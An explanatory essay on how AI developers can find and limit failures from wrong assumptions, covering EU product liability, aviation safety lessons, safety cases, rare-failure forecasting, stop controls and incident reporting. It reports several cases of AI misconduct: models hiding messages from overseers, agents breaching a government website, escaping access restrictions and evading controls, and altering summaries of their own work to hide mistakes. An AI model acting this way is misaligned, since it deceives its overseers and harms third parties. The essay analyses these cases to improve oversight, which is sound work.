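Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. In a typical product case, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay. The difference from negligence is smaller in the many American courts that consider foreseeable risks when deciding whether a product's design was defective.

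#### The European Union's new rules

The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, and its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends it. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

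Medsker and Virmani describe a retreat from regulation and point out that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. They don't mention the separate Product Liability Directive, which will give many people injured by AI a stronger claim than negligence law does.

The directive also contains an exception usually called the development-risk defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect when the product went on the market or into service, or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. A company that can update its software keeps some control over it, so the developer of an online AI model cannot rely only on what people knew at release.

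The test is "objective" because it refers to the most advanced knowledge that was accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, an adviser to the EU's highest court illustrated the limit of accessibility by saying that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Translation software has since made this example less convincing.

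This makes the defence narrower than Downer's category of epistemic accidents, which depends on what competent engineers had good reason to believe. If a university laboratory on another continent had published evidence of the defect, the manufacturer would probably be liable for the accident even if its engineers had reasoned well and the company deserved no blame.

The defence may also fail if the hazard is generally known. In 2001 an English court heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge ruled that the defence did not apply, because the risk was known even though nobody could detect it in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a court might rule that AI developers already know their models can fail on unfamiliar data,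 and reject the defence in almost every such case. Or it might decide that this knowledge is too vague to count as discovering a defect. Courts have not yet settled the question for AI.

Article 18 also lets EU countries depart from the defence. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and can introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the earlier directive.

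The directive also reduces what a victim has to prove about the cause. If a case is so technically complex that she would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, she may only have to show that this is likely. The court then presumes it to be true unless the manufacturer disproves it. A victim may therefore win without anyone having identified the parameters or training examples responsible.

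These rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Moffatt could not have used them to recover his fare, nor could Amazon's business customers have claimed for lost sales.

#### One failure, four states of knowledge

A hypothetical company sells an app that reads a glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses. A new arthritis drug changes the sensor's signal slightly, the model recommends too much insulin, and a patient ends up in hospital. The developers had assumed, without ever writing it down, that other medicines would not affect the signal. Who has to pay depends on what people could have known:

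| State of knowledge before the injury | Negligence | Strict liability with the defence | Strict liability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's testers had seen the problem and ignored it | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Nobody had seen it, but a cheap and obvious test would have revealed it | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| One accessible but obscure paper had described it | Liable only if a careful developer would have found the paper | Probably liable | Liable |
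| No existing method could have revealed it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The last case is the only one in which the patient is certain to bear the cost, unless her country excludes the defence. She is even less able to prepare for an unknown risk than the manufacturer, though manufacturers argue that they cannot set a price for such a risk and that unlimited liability would keep useful products off the market. If the app has a million users and the drug injures ten of them at a cost of €300,000 each, that is €3 per user. The company could have included this in the price, perhaps by insuring itself against unknown defects in general, whereas each victim faces a loss of €300,000 alone.

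The answer may also change while the app is on sale. Suppose three hospitals report low blood sugar in patients taking the arthritis drug, and the company leaves the model unchanged for six months. If a patient is injured after that, the company could no longer plausibly claim under either system that the defect was impossible to discover.

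## Learning from wrong assumptions and limiting their damage

The aviation industry has become so good at finding and correcting wrong assumptions that its record seems to contradict Downer's argument that no test can cover everything that matters. If he is right, nobody should be able to predict that a new airliner will be extremely reliable, yet regulators have usually done so correctly. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He cites a calculation that someone who took a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years would have about an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of roughly one in 10 million per flight.

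### Why airliners are safe

Downer argues that regulators mostly judge a new airliner by the record of earlier ones, whatever their paperwork suggests. They look at how earlier systems performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume the new aircraft will perform about as well.

This works because of three habits. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, so they meet rare conditions that no one would think to test in a laboratory. Investigators study each accident closely and sometimes search the ocean floor for years to find a cause. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and they put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades. Downer calls this "innovative restraint". Without it the other two habits would achieve much less, because lessons about cracks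 around one pattern of rivets are of little use for a new aircraft built without rivets.

Downer's counterexample is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with a radically new design. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, so he considers it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The lower rate would not have been unusual for an airliner of that period.

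Boeing's 787 is a better test of Downer's theory. It entered service in 2011 with a largely composite structure, which has held up well, and with large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. As the theory would suggest, the predictions were wrong about the new battery but not about the composite material, which already had decades of military service.

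Nuclear engineers cannot copy the airlines' method. In 2011 there were only about 400 commercial reactors, with many different designs. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, or one every three to nine years across 400 reactors. That is far more often than officially predicted, but it still gives engineers few accidents to learn from. Experts also tend to dismiss each one as irrelevant to other plants.

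### What AI developers have and lack

Language models have plenty of service experience. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had used it only once a week, the number of uses would have matched Concorde's 50,000 flights in about a minute. Developers can also replay a failure under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft, and correct every copy they host at once.

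However, people learn from failures only if they notice them, and AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI also took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached one of the agency's websites.

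AI developers show the least restraint in changing their designs. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, nearly ready, and then cancelled its release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the new model did worse than the old one on alignment tests, being less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. A good record for one model is therefore weak evidence even about the next version from the same company.

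The same case is somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public used the model. Aviation engineers preserve a lesson by keeping the design, but AI developers can turn it into a test that every later model must pass. They can also keep the controls around a model, such as its permissions, logs and stop controls, stable while the model itself changes. Neither method is as good as a stable design, since a new model may fail in a way that no old test covers. AI developers are probably better placed than aircraft makers to correct frequent, visible failures, but they are worse placed to correct rare or hidden ones, because they may replace the model before anyone notices the failure.

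### Writing assumptions down

People cannot check an assumption that nobody has stated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Manufacturers in several dangerous industries already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

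The makers of an insulin app, for example, might claim that the app's doses are safe because its sensor measures glucose accurately. A reviewer then adds a defeater, a specific reason the claim might be false, such as "another medicine changes the signal". The makers must rule it out with evidence or show that it is unresolved. Eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, bases confidence on ruling out such doubts rather than on collecting favourable results, but it still depends on somebody thinking of them.

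A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who try to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

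#### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to:

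- check training data for tasks that reward cheating
- measure whether models recognise tests, and set a level at which work must stop
- attack their own containment to find gaps
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm

The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment. They also included "pre-mortems", in which staff record their objections before a run starts, and approval by senior leaders. Mowshowitz thought the list would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about its reliance on listing risks, and he wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Both criticisms are sound, because listing the remaining risks does not prove that the list is complete, and a blocked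 attempt may be the only sign that a belief about the model is wrong.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. A company that writes and approves its own safety case has the same incentive as the people who produced the Nimrod safety case. OpenAI has not published an example in which writing a safety case exposed a false belief.

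#### Checking assumptions in use

A safety case describes what people believed when they wrote it. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, chosen so that crossing it casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. Uber, for example, could have measured how often its software changed an object's label.

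An indicator is less useful when conditions change suddenly, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. A company has to test assumptions that could fail this suddenly by simulating such an event.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in full in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

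| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles it safely | Engineers must fix it or restrict the car's use |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, but nobody has considered it | Engineers must search for it |

The unknown hazardous scenarios include those that lead to epistemic accidents. Under the standard, engineers are to search for these unknown scenarios, for example by driving long distances and testing random combinations of conditions, until the remaining risk is acceptably low, but the standard gives them no way to know how many are left.

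### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how likely the next surprise is. The method comes from the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose testers run an agent on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and sort its failures into types. Twelve types appear exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will produce a new type is:

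12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 per cent

The reason is that a result would have surprised someone who had seen the other 9,999 only if none of them was of the same type. That is true of exactly 12 results, so 12 in 10,000 is a good estimate of how often the next result will be a surprise.

If a million people then use the agent for similar tasks, about 1,200 of them should encounter a type of failure that the testers never saw. This estimate rests on only 12 results, so the true number could easily be half that or nearly twice that. It also depends on how finely the testers sort the failures. If they put everything strange into one category called "other", there may be no types that appear only once, and the estimate falls to zero.

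The estimate does not show what the new failures will be or how much harm they will do. It also holds only if conditions stay the same, so an estimate based on pump tests in a dry room does not cover failures caused by freezing fog. But it is useful against overconfidence, because a developer who still finds new types of failure every few hundred tests has no good grounds for claiming to have found nearly all of them.

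A different method starts with a behaviour developers already fear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere estimated how likely a model was to respond harmfully to each of a set of prompts, even when the probability was far too small for a normal test to detect. They then looked at how the highest probability rose as they added prompts.

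In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour. The riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million prompts will have a one in 10 chance. The researchers extrapolated more carefully, using a curve from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. They forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

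This forecast can warn developers when an ordinary clean test would not. However, they must name the behaviour in advance, and the prompts in deployment must resemble those in the test. A developer who used the method to look only for dangerous chemistry would not have discovered that a model trained on insecure code praised Nazis. The forecast also fails against a determined attacker, because he does not choose prompts at random.

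### Limiting harm whatever goes wrong

Leveson argues that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control. They should begin with the losses they want to prevent and work out which system states could lead to them. Then they should examine every command that people or machines give and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon. For example, a nuclear engineer can ask what would happen if every generator on the site stopped, even without predicting a particular tsunami.

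Leveson reports that when analysts applied her method to a new American missile defence system, they found so many ways an interceptor might launch by accident that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. Her account isn't independent, since she invented the method, and nobody can know whether any of those launches would have happened. Analysts using the method must still decide which losses matter and describe the system correctly.

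#### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage from an unknown failure by releasing a model to a few people first. Suppose users will give an agent a million tasks a day, and it fails badly once in 1,000 tasks. A release to 1 per cent of users would cause about 10 failures on the first day rather than 1,000. But if the agent fails badly only once in a million tasks, the developer would wait 100 days on average to see the first failure in the limited release.

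OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that exposed a wrong assumption. The company gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes got around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that judged a whole series of actions rather than each one separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

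OpenAI reported this success itself and replayed only a small set of cases. It published the account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. The staged release had exposed one false belief about restrictions, but a more dangerous one remained in the company's evaluations, which took place before the agents reached any users.

Developers can apply the same idea to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. This approach assumes that a small run shows how a large one will behave. OpenAI says that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, so the assumption may fail for the most capable models, where an error would matter most.

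#### Undoing the damage

An agent that moves files to an archive for 30 days does less harm than one that deletes them immediately, whatever caused the mistake. Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting a live system, which could not have happened if the company had made the deletion reversible within minutes. But reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and some actions can't be undone, such as OpenAI's agents opening non-public files on the Australian website.

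#### A second way to stop

A fallback must not depend on what it is meant to replace, as a failure at OpenAI on 20 September shows. An agent got past a restriction on outside access. According to Tom's Hardware, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

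A monitor and a stop control must both work to stop a dangerous run, so neither is a backup for the other. If each fails one time in 20, about 10 per cent of dangerous runs will continue. Adding an independent second stop control, equally unreliable, would reduce that to about 5 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from the monitor.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and built a new control. Someone must still give the order, but the control can then prevent further output from a research job within 35 seconds. It works through the computers that run the model, so it no longer depends on each research team having built a working shutdown of its own.

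### Sharing what went wrong

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United identified the false assumption and warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines had no way of hearing about it. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

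The accident helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report mistakes and near misses in confidence, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. The NTSB, which can demand evidence and is separate from the FAA and the airlines, investigates accidents.

Parts of such a system already exist for AI. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. American rules also require companies to report self-driving car crashes.

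For language models, these duties mostly begin once someone has been hurt or something important has been damaged. California makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 2026 incidents happened in training or evaluation and injured nobody. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

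Reporting near misses therefore remains mostly voluntary. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers should preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators, check that monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting, and share near misses with the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the advice draws on established methods for handling computer attacks.

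OpenAI admitted in September that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under its new framework, any employee can ask the company to investigate and publish a case, but technical staff decide whether it does. The six cases it released with the framework included models that had altered summaries of their own work to hide mistakes. Other developers could immediately check whether their own models do the same.

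Companies have reasons not to publish near misses, since a published report may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a defect. Independent investigators reduce this problem only if they can get the evidence. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but unlike the NTSB, it cannot demand a company's records.

### When the first failure could be a catastrophe

Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from fatal crashes. People would not accept this method for a technology whose first serious failure could kill millions. Downer similarly argues that because engineers cannot know the true chance of a reactor meltdown, societies should examine the consequences of one as well as its likelihood, and perhaps reconsider nuclear power altogether.

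American regulators examined the consequences of a major reactor accident in a 1957 study, but a 1975 study claimed to show that such accidents were too unlikely to be worth considering. According to Downer, emergency planners then prepared evacuations for small leaks, and operators kept building several reactors on one site, where the failure of one could endanger the others. For AI, the equivalent precaution would be to plan for a safeguard's failure even if a safety case concludes that it will not fail.

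Supporters of gradual development can reply that smaller failures usually precede a catastrophe. Researchers discovered the danger of SDF20 by testing it in pots of soil, and emergent misalignment in a laboratory experiment, before either had hurt anyone. Learning from small failures can work if the small system resembles the large one and the experiment stays contained. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so testing some AI systems may itself cause the first accident.

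OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that would apply before such a test. The Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

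Thresholds of this kind put the burden of proof on the developer, as NASA's older rule did before Challenger. However, all the evidence available at a threshold comes from weaker models, and it may not apply to the stronger one. A developer might reasonably go ahead on that evidence if the stronger model's failure could be contained and reversed, but otherwise good results from weaker models would be poor grounds for building it.
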